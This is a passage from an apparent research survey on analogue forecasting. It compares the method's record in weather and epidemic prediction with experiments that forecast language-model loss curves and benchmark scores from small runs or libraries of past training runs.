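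The shape of the rise might recur once the forecaster has put the scores on a logit scale and lined up the histories by level. Suppose every benchmark followed a logistic curve, an S-shape that becomes a straight line on the logit scale. After alignment, benchmarks would differ only in how fast they rise, so D would be 1 and 60 histories would be plenty. If each also had its own ceiling, as MMLU does at about 93%, D would be 2, and a 10% match would take about 100 histories. If the speed could also change partway up, D would be 3, and the same match would take 1,000. The forecaster would need data, not a theorem about recurrence, to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth.

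If the shapes are simple enough for 60 histories to cover, they are probably simple enough to write down as a formula, which the forecaster could fit directly instead of searching for analogues. Popovich compares these two approaches on the three-variable system. Fitting a model took 107 steps to reach a tolerance of one in a million, while the estimated wait for an analogue that close was 2 trillion steps. The comparison isn't quite fair, as Popovich acknowledges, because the tolerance for the fitted model refers to one of its internal settings and not to the distance between two states. The fitted model also can't extend the forecast past the limit that chaos sets. Still, the comparison shows that waiting for a match can take far more history than fitting a simple model when one is available.

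The library still has one advantage over a fitted curve, because the early part of a logistic rise is very little help in estimating where it will level off.

### Whether a simpler description solves the problem

Forecasters can try to reduce the history they need by describing each benchmark with fewer numbers. If they use only the latest score and the gain over the last quarter, they have at most two dimensions to match, however complicated AI development is. Meteorologists responded to van den Dool's result by reducing dimensions, and Platzer and colleagues report that it is now usual to do this as far as possible before searching. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* finds that two factors account for most of the variation in how models score across benchmarks. This suggests that AI scores are simple in that respect, but it doesn't show that they follow simple paths over time.

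The reply works when the details left out have little effect. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a system of large, slow variables coupled to small, fast ones. Its full dimension was about 10, but at a coarse scale it behaved as if it had about three, so rough matches could still help to forecast the slow part. Real tides have a very high true dimension because of small-scale turbulence, but the water level has an effective dimension of only three or four and can be predicted well from past records. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin, however, produced their tide tables by fitting perhaps 10 or 20 regular cycles, with frequencies known from astronomy, to each port's records, not by matching.

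Benchmark scores leave out some of the main causes of AI progress, such as computing power, so they seem more like El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, than like tides. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* matched 13 months of average sea temperature in one region to the record since 1950 and found six similar years. This simple description made matches available, but three of the years developed into an El Niño and three didn't, and temperatures the following January ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. That was only somewhat better than choosing years at random, and the best statistical and physical models gave a narrower range.

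Platzer and Chapron tested how much a perfect match would help. They simulated a system with three visible variables and random disturbances that stood in for unseen small-scale motion. One set of 50 forecasts started from analogues, and another started from the exact visible state but with different disturbances. Except at very short range, the spread of the two sets grew in much the same way. Closer matches on the visible variables would therefore have helped only briefly. If unseen causes matter as much in AI, adding more benchmarks to a library of scores will soon stop improving the forecasts.

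Longer histories can recover some of the missing information, but the standard theorem requires more than 2D past values, where D is the system's true dimension. If D is three, the forecaster needs at least seven quarterly scores, but the benchmark may be only a year old. The search would still need about 1,000 histories for a 10% match, because that number depends on D, not on how many past values each history contains.

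Another way to deal with a small library is to combine several poor matches into a closer one. Van den Dool did this with "constructed analogues", in which the weights can be negative. In the invented example of three benchmarks, weights of about 2.7 for A, 0.9 for B and −2.4 for C reproduce the new benchmark's scores of 10%, 18% and 30% exactly, but only because three adjustable weights can fit any three numbers. The same weights forecast 30% for the next quarter and 23% for the one after, which is impossible because a frontier score cannot fall.

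A forecaster also can't easily check that D is low by measuring it. Popovich cites an upper limit of about 2·log₁₀N on the dimension that N data points can reveal, which is 3.6 for 60 points, so a small library will make a complicated system look low-dimensional. Even a long series can be misleading. A standard calculation gives a dimension of about 2.3 for 3,330 monthly sunspot counts, which suggests that analogues should work well. Popovich compared analogue forecasts of the real series with forecasts of a scrambled version that kept the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations but had no underlying rule. The error on the scrambled series was only 1.2 times as large, whereas the same comparison for a chaotic laser with a similar measured dimension gave a ratio of 3.9.

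## The record in weather and epidemics

Meteorologists invented analogue forecasting but have largely stopped relying on it. Epidemiologists took it up in 2003 and have had more success. Their results are the closest available guide to how well the method might work on AI benchmarks, because every epidemic, like every benchmark, produces a new curve with a start, a rise and an end.

### Weather

In *Atmospheric Predictability as Revealed by Naturally Occurring Analogues*, Lorenz (1969) found no truly good matches between states of the atmosphere, so he could measure the growth of only fairly large differences between similar states. The smallest of these differences doubled in about eight days, and he estimated by extrapolation that much smaller ones would double in about two and a half days. Liddle, Moosmüller and Lewis (2023), in *System Predictability Assessed by Low Wavenumber Fourier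 Components and Analogue Pair Progression*, credit his work on analogue pairs with establishing a 10-to-14-day limit on predicting large-scale weather patterns.

The lack of good matches also helps explain why physical models displaced analogues. A physical model starts from measurements of today's atmosphere, so its initial error is only as large as the errors in those measurements. An analogue forecast starts from another day's atmosphere, which differs from today's by much more than the measurement error. Better instruments and faster computers keep improving physical models, while the record of past weather available for analogues grows slowly.

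Analogues lasted longer in seasonal forecasting, which predicts average conditions months ahead. By 2014, according to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, seasonal forecasters had largely abandoned them too, because newer systems had proved more accurate. The article advised against predicting that winter's El Niño from the six most similar past years, three of which had El Niño conditions and three normal conditions. Scientists had observed the tropical Pacific well for only about 60 years, and few of those years had an El Niño or its cold counterpart, La Niña.

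In replies to readers, the article's author considered matching on several climate patterns at once but expected little benefit, because good matches would become even rarer. The author preferred regression, which uses every year on record, because a forecast from six imperfect cases depends too much on luck. The author also admitted assuming that physical models forecast better than analogues. The two were hard to compare because so few people still made analogue forecasts.

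Forecasters still look up past cases for ideas about what might happen. One of the six similar years was 1986, when a late-starting El Niño lasted into a second year and grew stronger. The article called it foolhardy to predict a repeat from so few examples, though a very strong El Niño developed in 2015–16. Meteorologists also use analogues to correct physical models, by finding past forecasts that resemble today's and checking what weather followed. Researchers such as Liddle and colleagues still use analogue pairs to study how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

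### Seasonal flu

Viboud, Boëlle and colleagues (2003), in *Prediction of the spread of influenza epidemics by the method of analogues*, tested the method on 938 consecutive weeks of French data on flu-like illness, from 1984 to 2002. They forecast cases 1 to 10 weeks ahead for the whole country and each of its 21 regions. They compared the method with autoregressive models, which predict the next value from a weighted sum of the latest ones. In the regions, the correlation between forecast and actual cases ranged from 0.81 to 0.66 for analogues, and from 0.73 to −0.09 for the autoregressive models. The national results were similar.

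The autoregressive models were nearly as good as the analogues at the short end of that range but useless at the long end, where the analogues still followed the season fairly well. This is probably because records of past winters contain whole epidemics, including the peak and the decline, whereas a weighted sum of recent values has no information about when a rise usually ends.

This was a fairly easy test, though. A forecast that was always half the true number would still correlate perfectly with it. Flu also returns every winter, so a forecaster could have predicted some of the rise and fall from the date alone.

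Moniz and colleagues used analogues to forecast flu-like illness four weeks ahead among US military personnel, their families and other people with military health cover in 40 states, from 2010 to 2013. They compared the analogues with a simpler forecast, the average for the same date in the previous four years. The table gives the average errors across the states.

| Method | Error in height of the peak | Error in total cases |
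|---|---|---|
| Average of the previous four years | 25.4% | 13.7% |
| Analogues matched on cases | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| Analogues matched on cases and dew point | 12.3% | 12.2% |

Without the dew point, the analogues predicted the peak's height better than the calendar average but did worse on total cases. They also produced false spikes in the middle of the year and put many peaks in the wrong week. Moniz and colleagues called the performance inconsistent and often no better than the simple average. Adding the dew point made the good forecasts somewhat better and the bad ones much better, although the researchers also reduced the number of analogues from three to two. Humidity and temperature affect how flu spreads, so this result supports matching on a cause as well as on the curve.

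Analogues have done worse against mechanistic models, which simulate how an infection spreads. These models typically divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and calculate how many move from one group to the next. Each week, the forecaster adjusts the simulation to fit the latest case counts and then runs it forward.

Yang, Olson and Shaman (2016), in *Forecasting Influenza Outbreaks in Boroughs and Neighborhoods of New York City*, used analogues only as a baseline. They had data on seven outbreaks in 42 neighbourhoods and weighted past seasons by their correlation with the current one. They also let the analogue method use later outbreaks, which no real forecaster could do. Their mechanistic models still largely outperformed it at predicting when flu would reach a given level.

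Flu is harder to forecast in Hong Kong because it can arrive at any time of year and some epidemics last more than a year. *Forecasting Influenza Epidemics in Hong Kong* (Yang, Cowling and colleagues, 2015) studied 16 years of epidemics there. When the better mechanistic model predicted a peak one to three weeks away, it was accurate to within a week 37% of the time. A "simple analog forecast" was clearly less accurate. But that method only picked a past epidemic at random and copied its time to peak, without comparing the shapes of the curves, so its poor results are little evidence about methods that do compare them.

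Analogues had a fairer test in Yamana, Kandula and Shaman (2017), *Individual versus superensemble forecasts of seasonal influenza outbreaks in the United States*. Their analogue method compared the latest eight weeks of flu data with earlier seasons from 48 states and 97 cities, and they ranked it against 20 mechanistic systems and a weighted combination of all 21. It gave the best forecast of the peak's height 17.1% of the time, more often than any other method and nearly four times as often as expected by chance. But 17.7% of its forecasts of the peak's height were among the four worst, about the rate expected by chance, and its average error was larger than a typical rival's.

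The 20 mechanistic systems shared many components and tended to make similar forecasts, so the analogue forecast often differed from theirs, whether it was right or wrong. That made it useful in the combined forecast, where it received between 10% and 53% of the weight for predicting the week of the peak. The combined forecast of the peak's height was among the four worst less than 0.5% of the time. Analogue forecasts of AI progress might be similarly useful alongside other forecasts, if their errors differ from those of trend extrapolation.

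### Borrowing from other outbreaks

A new disease has no past outbreaks to match. Yamana and colleagues left out the 2008–09 and 2009–10 flu seasons, when a new strain caused a pandemic. They explained that their analogue method assumes an outbreak will be similar in timing and size to earlier ones, so it is not appropriate for pandemics. Their results therefore show how well the method works in ordinary flu seasons.

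Moniz and colleagues kept the 2009 pandemic in their library. They argued that a forecaster can recognise the start of a pandemic only if the library contains one, and that in an ordinary year the search won't select the pandemic weeks because they don't match. This works only if an ordinary season never begins like a pandemic. The forecaster also has only one pandemic to copy. Moniz and colleagues' forecasts started in May 2010, so they never tested the approach on a new pandemic.

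COVID-19 spread through countries at different times, so Morel and colleagues could also fill a library with waves from other countries when a country had no similar wave in its own past. From August 2022 to March 2023 they submitted forecasts to the European Covid-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many teams before anyone knew the outcomes. This table shows the Hub's error ratios converted to skill scores, where 0 means no better than a persistence forecast and 1 means perfect.

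| Weeks ahead | Analogues | The Hub's combined forecast | A statistical model (ARIMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.256 | 0.182 | −0.005 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.169 | −0.020 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.012 | −0.001 |
| 4 | −0.111 | −0.105 | 0.048 |

For the first three weeks, the analogue forecasts were more accurate than every other forecast in the comparison, including the combined one. By the fourth week, they were less accurate than assuming no change. Their 50% ranges were also too narrow, containing the outcome only 33% to 39% of the time.

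This is the best evidence for the method from live forecasts, but COVID-19 was no longer a new disease when those forecasts were made. Morel and colleagues took their first curve from each country 150 days into its epidemic, and their library covered two years of the pandemic, so nobody could have built it in March 2020.

### Simulating the missing library

Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, solved the shortage by inventing the outbreaks. They generated them from a standard model of an epidemic:

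- dS/dt = −βSI
- dI/dt = βSI − γI
- dR/dt = γI

S, I and R are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infected and recovered. β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. At the start of an outbreak, β/γ is roughly the number of people one infected person infects. Murph and colleagues varied this ratio from about 1.1 to 19.2, a range that covers flu, Zika, dengue and COVID-19.

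Each run of these equations produces at most one wave. To imitate real epidemics, they joined several waves with random starting times, rescaled them and added noise. They cut the results into 18,387 short stretches. To make a forecast, they compared the week-to-week changes in the latest five weeks of real cases with those in every stretch, and took the median of what followed the 4,422 closest matches. They chose these settings using a separate set of simulated outbreaks, so the method used no historical disease data.

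They tested it by forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to March 2023, using only the data available on each date. It beat about 78% of the 57 models from the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub on average error, and about 76% of 54 models on a score that also accounts for the predicted ranges.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because many of the Hub's models were poor. In an earlier evaluation of the Hub's forecasts, only 7 of 22 models beat a persistence forecast, which always predicts no change. Murph and colleagues therefore also compared their method with the ten strongest models, and it beat at least half of those too. They don't claim that it is better than the Hub's models. They developed it after the event, knowing how accurate it was on the real data, while the Hub's teams had to work during a pandemic.

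The method ranked lower in the first weeks of the test because it failed to predict a dip in cases just before October 2020. This matters because it is meant for the early part of an outbreak. The months before August 2020 would have been an even better test, but the Hub had not kept the versions of the data available at the time. Murph and colleagues could only illustrate forecasts from that period, using figures that health agencies had since corrected.

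The researchers argue that unrealistic outbreaks in the library do no harm because a search for close matches will not select them. This argument is weaker than it looks because their forecast uses 24% of the library, compared with 0.4% in Morel and colleagues' method. At that share, the forecast depends partly on which outbreaks the researchers chose to simulate and how many of each.

A simulated library also makes it harder to estimate uncertainty. Murph and colleagues made theirs as varied as possible, so the spread among the matches would partly reflect that variety and could be too wide. They instead based their forecast ranges on the method's recent errors, an approach that required about 11 weeks of data. Over the whole test, the ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should have.

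Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, then tested whether simulated outbreaks are more useful than real outbreaks of other diseases. They trained neural networks to forecast from the last 20 weeks of a series. A trained network doesn't search a library as analogue forecasting does, but it also depends on the training series resembling the new one. They trained one network on real respiratory diseases recorded before 2020, two on simulations of an evolving virus, and one on all of these data. According to the March 2026 preprint, there were 2,167 real series and 36,600 simulated series of total cases. The researchers made the simulated series from only about 1,830 separate runs, altering each in 20 ways to imitate messy data.

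On COVID-19 cases from June 2020 to December 2022, the networks' errors were 7% to 22% smaller than those of a persistence forecast. Training on simulated outbreaks generally worked better than training on real ones, and training on both worked best. These differences remained when Osthus and colleagues gave every network the same number of examples, so the amount of data didn't fully explain them.

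They suspected that COVID-19 looked more like the simulations. They trained a classifier to tell simulated curves from those of real respiratory diseases, then tested it on COVID-19 curves, which were not in its training data. It labelled more than 90% of them as simulated. A library of real but unsuitable histories can therefore be worse than an invented one. Someone forecasting AI progress could make the same mistake by filling a library with old benchmarks only because their histories were available.

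The largest error came from a network trained on simulated curves of single virus variants but used to forecast total cases. The same simulator produced both kinds of curve, but a total combines several variants that rise and fall at different times. Forecasting each variant separately and adding the results worked better, especially when cases were about to fall. A frontier score also combines several developers' results, so a library of single developers' histories might be a poor basis for forecasting it.

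The comparison with real-time forecasts again gives the networks an advantage. Four of the eight combinations of network and input beat the US Hub's combined forecast, but they used corrected data, and the ones that forecast variants separately also used genetic data that arrived too late for live forecasting. Osthus and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator might reflect what scientists had learned from COVID-19, even though the training used no COVID-19 data.

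A forecaster of AI could also simulate a library, for example from thousands of S-shaped curves with different speeds and ceilings, which would easily provide enough histories for close matches. But epidemiologists can base their simulations on equations for how infections spread and on measured reproduction numbers for many diseases. Without an equivalent for AI, the forecaster would have to guess how often progress stalls or speeds up, and the forecast would largely reflect that guess. The method would also then depend on someone's equations, which analogue forecasting otherwise avoids.

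### When analogues were worth using

Analogue forecasting did best when the same process had run many times and the forecast was short-range. Forecasters could draw on 18 years of flu seasons in France and on dozens of countries for COVID-19. Other methods did better when the record held only seven outbreaks in New York or six similar years in the Pacific. AI has a few dozen overlapping benchmark histories, so it is probably closer to the New York and Pacific cases.

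The useful forecast horizon was usually no longer than the stretch of data matched. Morel and colleagues matched four weeks of data and beat persistence for three weeks. Viboud and colleagues could forecast up to ten weeks ahead, but the epidemics they studied followed a regular winter season. If the COVID-19 ratio held for benchmarks, which nobody has tested, three quarters of scores would support a forecast of about two quarters. That might help a company schedule its next safety tests, but it is too short for most legislation.

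How well analogues appeared to perform also depended on what they were compared with. They easily beat autoregressive models, only partly beat a calendar average, and mostly lost to mechanistic models that forecasters updated every week. AI has no accepted mechanistic model, so analogues would face weaker competition there. But persistence, which predicts no change, would be too weak a baseline. It was often hard to beat for COVID-19 cases, which rose and fell, but frontier scores on an unsaturated benchmark keep rising, so almost any upward forecast will beat it. A fair test for AI would compare analogues with a trend line on the logit scale.

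Many of the worst errors in epidemic forecasting came at turning points, such as the dip before October 2020. A frontier score never dips like that, but a sudden jump or an early plateau would be similarly hard to forecast.

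## Experiments that match a training run's curve to a finished one

Machine-learning researchers have used stored learning curves to forecast new ones since at least 2004. The work began in meta-learning, which uses results from earlier tasks to speed up new ones. It assumes, as analogue forecasting does, that "similar tasks yield similar learning curves" (Vanschoren, 2018, *Meta-Learning*). More recent experiments on language models have produced some of the most accurate forecasts of this kind, partly because developers can make the analogues themselves.

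### Borrowing the nearest finished curve

Rui Leite and Pavel Brazdil, of the University of Porto, first used stored curves to predict how much data an algorithm needs before its accuracy stops improving. *Improving Progressive Sampling via Meta-Learning on Learning Curves* describes that method, which needs results from only four samples of the new data. Leite and Brazdil (2005), in *Predicting Relative Performance of Classifiers from Samples*, then tried to predict which of two algorithms would be more accurate on a new dataset, without training both on all of it. Their curves plot accuracy against the number of training examples. The method has four steps:

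1. Train both algorithms on small samples of the new dataset, starting with 91 examples and making each sample about 1.4 times as large as the last.
2. Compare these partial curves with the same stretch of the stored curves from other datasets, adding up the squared differences for both algorithms.
3. Take the three nearest datasets.
4. Average each algorithm's accuracy on those three at the size of the full new dataset, and choose the algorithm with the higher average.

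They tested it on 30 datasets with two common algorithms, a decision tree and a support vector machine. Using only the first sample of 91 examples, the method chose correctly for 23 datasets. A rival method that compared general characteristics of the datasets chose correctly for 20, and always giving the more common answer would have been right for 16.

Larger samples should have helped, but accuracy fell as they added more. Leite and Brazdil's explanation was that the nearest stored curve often lay entirely above or below the new one, and the forecast kept that gap however much of the curve they matched. They therefore multiplied each retrieved curve by a factor f that brought it as close as possible to the new one:

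f = Σ(aⱼ·rⱼ·wⱼ²) / Σ(rⱼ²·wⱼ²)

Here aⱼ is the new curve's accuracy on sample j, rⱼ is the retrieved curve's accuracy, and wⱼ is the sample size, so larger samples count for more. Rescaling made the choices worse with only a few samples, probably because a few noisy results give a poor estimate of f, but it helped with more than five. With seven samples, the method was right 86.6% of the time and ran 5.4 times faster than cross-validation, the usual procedure of repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. With twelve samples, it was no longer faster.

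Leite and Brazdil (2008), in the *Planning to Learn 2008 Proceedings*, report a larger test of a 2007 version of the method, on 40 datasets and all 15 pairings of six algorithms. It scored 92% on average, compared with 81% for using dataset characteristics and 78% for always choosing the most common answer. It took about a seventh as long as cross-validation. However, the scoring was lenient because any answer counted as correct when two algorithms did not differ significantly on a dataset.

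### Matching on shape or on level

Leite and Brazdil chose the neighbours first and then rescaled them. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) points out that rescaling every stored curve before choosing could produce different neighbours, because the search would then depend more on the curves' shape than on their level.

In an invented example, an algorithm's accuracy on the first three samples of a new dataset is 60%, 66% and 70%. Stored curve A began 61%, 65%, 68% and ended at 71%. Stored curve B began 72%, 79.2%, 84% and ended at 90%. A is much closer in level, so a forecaster who chooses a curve before rescaling will pick A, scale it up slightly and predict about 72%. B is exactly 1.2 times the new curve at all three points, so a forecaster who rescales the stored curves before choosing will pick B and predict 90 / 1.2, or 75%.

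Whether to rescale curves before or after matching them depends on the data. Matching on shape makes sense if the level mainly reflects how hard the dataset is, but matching on level is safer for scores near a ceiling. Mohr and van Rijn describe a later method, by Chandrashekaran and Lane, that gives shape even more weight because it rescales first and can also shift a curve up or down.

They also note that this line of work assumes the stored datasets are at least as large as the new one. Otherwise the library has no result at the size the forecaster needs. A training run larger than any before it poses the same problem. A forecaster can avoid it by measuring progress as a fraction of the planned training, because even a small finished run then covers 0 to 100%.

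### Scaling collapse

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that loss curves measured in this way can be almost identical for models of different sizes. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some learned to predict chess moves and others to predict small images piece by piece. The raw curves differed in length and height, but they nearly coincided after this normalisation:

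ℓ(x) = (L(xT) − L₀) / (L(T) − L₀)

T is the length of the run, x is the fraction completed, and L(xT) is the loss at that point. L₀ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its training data became. Qiu and colleagues estimated it by fitting a scaling law to the final losses. Every normalised curve ends at ℓ = 1 when x = 1, so the finding is that the curves also agree before the end. They call this agreement scaling collapse.

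It depends on compute-optimal training, in which the developer divides a fixed amount of computing power between model size and training data so as to get the lowest loss. A simple scaling law shows why. Suppose a model with p parameters has this loss after training on t tokens (the small pieces into which text or other data is split):

L = L₀ + t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

Computing power is roughly proportional to t × p. For a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when μ·t^(−μ) = ν·p^(−ν). At the end of a compute-optimal run, the data term is therefore always r = ν/μ times the size term, whatever the size of the model. Putting this into the normalisation gives

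ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The number of parameters cancels out, so every model follows the same curve. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate, the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model. Most developers lower the learning rate during a run, which changes the curve's shape, but Qiu and colleagues found that the change is nearly the same for models of every size.

To judge how close the match was, they also repeated runs of the same model with different random starting points. With a constant learning rate, the normalised curves of different models varied about as much as these repeats. When the learning rate fell to zero by the end, the curves varied less than the repeats for up to the last half of training. This can happen because the normalisation divides each run by its own final loss, and a run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually finishes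 with a slightly high loss too. A forecaster can use this, because the current loss already reflects much of the random variation that will affect the final loss.

The collapse is easy to break. In the chess experiment, training worked best when the amount of data grew in proportion to model size raised to the power 1.02. Changing the exponent to 1.2 made the final losses only slightly worse but visibly separated the curves. In another experiment, with a simpler type of network, using the same learning rate for every model instead of adjusting it for size separated the curves, even among small models whose final losses were almost the same. The curves also failed to match when the value subtracted from the losses was far from the irreducible loss.

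### Forecasting a large run from a small one

Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, turned this regularity into a forecasting method for language models. They work at Cerebras Systems, a maker of AI chips, and analysed about 600 loss curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. They also trained a new family of models, Celerity, with up to 3.9 billion. The curves of different sizes matched when three settings were the same:

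- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes over the run
- the timescale of AdamW, the algorithm that updates the model, which is roughly the fraction of the run over which it averages its updates

The timescale is τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay (which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero), and D is the total number of training tokens. Developers can therefore change the batch size without changing the curve's shape if they adjust the weight decay to keep τ constant. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in both timescale and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not match.

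To forecast a large run, a developer trains a small model with the same three settings and divides its loss curve by its final loss. The developer then trains the large model part of the way, for example to 30%, and looks for the final loss that, when the partial curve is divided by it, best matches the same stretch of the small model's scaled curve. If the small model's loss at 30% was 1.15 times its final loss, and the large model's loss at 30% is 2.53, the forecast is 2.53 / 1.15, or 2.20. The full method matches a whole stretch instead of a single point, which reduces the effect of noise.

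Bergsma and colleagues did not subtract the irreducible loss, because the curves aligned best when they left it in. This contradicts Qiu and colleagues' result, and Bergsma and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

Training a small model for every combination of settings would take a lot of compute, so they also fitted a formula to 112 curves from the 111-million-parameter models. It predicts the normalised curve from the timescale and the tokens per parameter. Its average error was 1.37% on those curves and between 0.54% and 1.07% on four larger model sizes. The error was lowest for the largest models, but only seven curves came from that size. These figures exclude the first fifth of training, and they measure how well the formula reproduces the shape of a curve whose final loss is already known, not how well it forecasts that loss.

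The tests of early stopping also used the formula, so they are not pure analogue forecasts. The aim was to find the best weight decay for a large model without finishing a run for every candidate. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, forecasts made after 30% of training identified a setting with almost the lowest possible final loss. For one with 3.3 billion, 10% was enough. With five candidates, stopping every run at 30% and finishing only the one with the best forecast takes as much compute as 5 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 2.2 full runs, instead of five. Choosing the run with the lowest loss so far worked early in training for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

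Results were more mixed when the batch size varied and the weight decay stayed fixed, a combination that changes the timescale. With 1.7 billion parameters, the forecasts beat the simple choice only after 40% of training. In three of the four tests, the forecasts of final loss had much smaller average errors than a persistence forecast. The exception came from one run with a very large batch, whose loss was so noisy for the first 60% of training that it could not be aligned properly.

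The same comparison can reveal a faulty run. The raw loss of a 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model rose visibly only after 90% of training. Comparison with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the problem had started at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of computers. That led the team to a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only with certain batch sizes. They fixed it and restarted from before the problem began, and the new run followed the smaller model's curve closely.

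But a run can leave the expected curve without being faulty. The larger Celerity models with the most data per parameter also drifted from it late in training, because their loss on the training data improved more than expected, while their loss on text kept out of training stayed in line with projections. A developer who sees a gap therefore has to find out whether the run is faulty or the small model is no longer a good analogue.

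### Forecasts before the run begins

Aligning a partial curve requires starting the expensive run. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, avoid this by combining the common shape with a scaling law that predicts the final loss. Using models with 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters, they forecast the whole loss curve of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. They estimated from the data how much loss to subtract, and ignored the early part of training, before the curves settle into their common shape. Their average error was 0.16%, compared with 1.06% using Qiu and colleagues' normalisation. However, the target was only 1.7 times as large as the biggest model used for fitting, whereas Bergsma and colleagues' formula covered a thirtyfold increase in size.

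Bu and colleagues also found the collapse with a different optimiser, Muon, and in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. *Abra* (Chickering, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a family of image generators with 60 million to 2 billion parameters.

### Why training runs are a favourable case

All these developers made the conditions recur, which weather forecasters can't do. Training a small model with the same data, schedule and timescale as the large one largely removes the error caused by a difference in the underlying rule. The two curves then have almost the same shape, so a library containing one finished run may be enough.

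A benchmark's history combines the work of competing companies, so nobody controls it in this way. The Llama 2 curves failed to match even though one company trained the whole family, which suggests that uncontrolled histories will match much less well. Bergsma and colleagues also tested only runs that used each piece of data once and kept the same data mix throughout. They warn that the patterns may change if developers repeat data or switch to a special mix near the end, as many now do.

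Loss also differs from a benchmark score because it measures how well a model predicts the next token, averaged over a large amount of text, while a benchmark may test one narrow skill. In the Celerity family, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose steadily with model size, from 46% to 65%. But on one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions named BoolQ, the five models scored 53%, 61%, 48%, 65% and 67%, from smallest to largest. A forecaster who knew the third model's exact final loss would still not have expected it to score below the smallest model.

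Bu and colleagues extend their method to scores that follow more regular curves, such as accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. Their curves come from models that one team trained with a common recipe, but other experiments have tried to forecast scores and rewards from more varied collections of past runs.

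## Experiments that forecast a training run from a library of past runs

Forecasters who can't train a matching small model have to use whatever runs others have logged. Two projects from 2026 tested this approach on public training runs by giving a forecaster the first 20% of a run and asking it to predict the rest. Past runs helped a great deal when the library contained runs closely related to the new one, and much less otherwise.

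### NeuNeu

Developers often predict a model's score on a task with a logistic scaling law, an S-shaped curve that converts average loss into accuracy. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that one formula can't fit every task, because some scores rise steadily during training while others level off or fall. They instead trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to learn these patterns from past runs.

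The library held 144 public runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. Each run had scores on 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 accuracy curves. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies measured so far and the amount of computation between measurements. It also takes the probability that the partly trained model gives to each correct token in a sample of 256,000 tokens. It predicts a median and a range for the accuracy at any later point.

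On new runs, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. The comparison favoured the logistic laws in one way, because Hu and colleagues gave them the run's true future loss, which no real forecaster would know. But the logistic laws made no use of the run's early scores, and NeuNeu did. The comparison also left out a persistence forecast, so it doesn't show how much NeuNeu improves on assuming that accuracy stays where it was at the 20% mark.

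NeuNeu's 80% ranges contained the outcome 77.6% of the time. NeuNeu picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Its average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag but 5.3 points on BoolQ, which also gave erratic results in the Celerity models.

Hu and colleagues also tested unfamiliar kinds of model, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that is only partly a transformer. NeuNeu still had the lowest error of any method, while the logistic laws' errors were about four times as large as on familiar models. They also withheld 13 tasks from NeuNeu's training, and it predicted results on them better than logistic laws fitted to those tasks.

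### How close trained predictors come to analogue forecasting

NeuNeu depends on the same assumption as analogue forecasting. It kept about 90% of its improvement over the logistic laws when it used only the accuracy curves, without token probabilities. But it doesn't search a library when it makes a forecast. Training condenses the 144 runs into 19.5 million parameters, so a user can't see which past runs a forecast came from, or remove one and recalculate. NeuNeu is good evidence that past runs help to predict new ones, but weaker evidence for copying the few most similar runs.

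Prior-fitted networks are further from analogue forecasting because they learn from artificial curves, much as the epidemic forecasts used simulated outbreaks. LC-PFN learned from a large set of these curves and forecasts a new run from its early part alone. In Hu and colleagues' test, it did about as well as the logistic laws. A related network, FT-PFN, can also take in several finished curves and their training settings when it makes a forecast. This makes it more like an analogue method, because a user can change the library without retraining the network.

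All these methods need informative early scores. On a hard benchmark, a model may fail nearly every question for much of its training, so good and bad runs look the same. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, avoid this by having the model read expert solutions and measuring how well it predicts each next token, for example by how often the expert's token is among its top guesses. These measures change smoothly during training, and extrapolating accuracy from them over an 18-fold increase in computing power gave roughly half the error of existing methods.

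That is trend extrapolation, but a forecaster could also use these measures to match runs while the runs still score near zero. Outsiders would struggle to do this for the leading commercial models, because the measures require a model's probabilities for every possible next token.

### A direct test of analogues

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, built a test called Tea Leaves from 682 public runs. It has 150 runs each of pretraining (the first and longest stage), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good answers). 184 people posted the other 232 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Forecasters see the first 20% of a run and predict eight later points. The test measures skill against persistence and averages the results across runs with a geometric mean, so halving the error on one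 run and doubling it on another cancel out.

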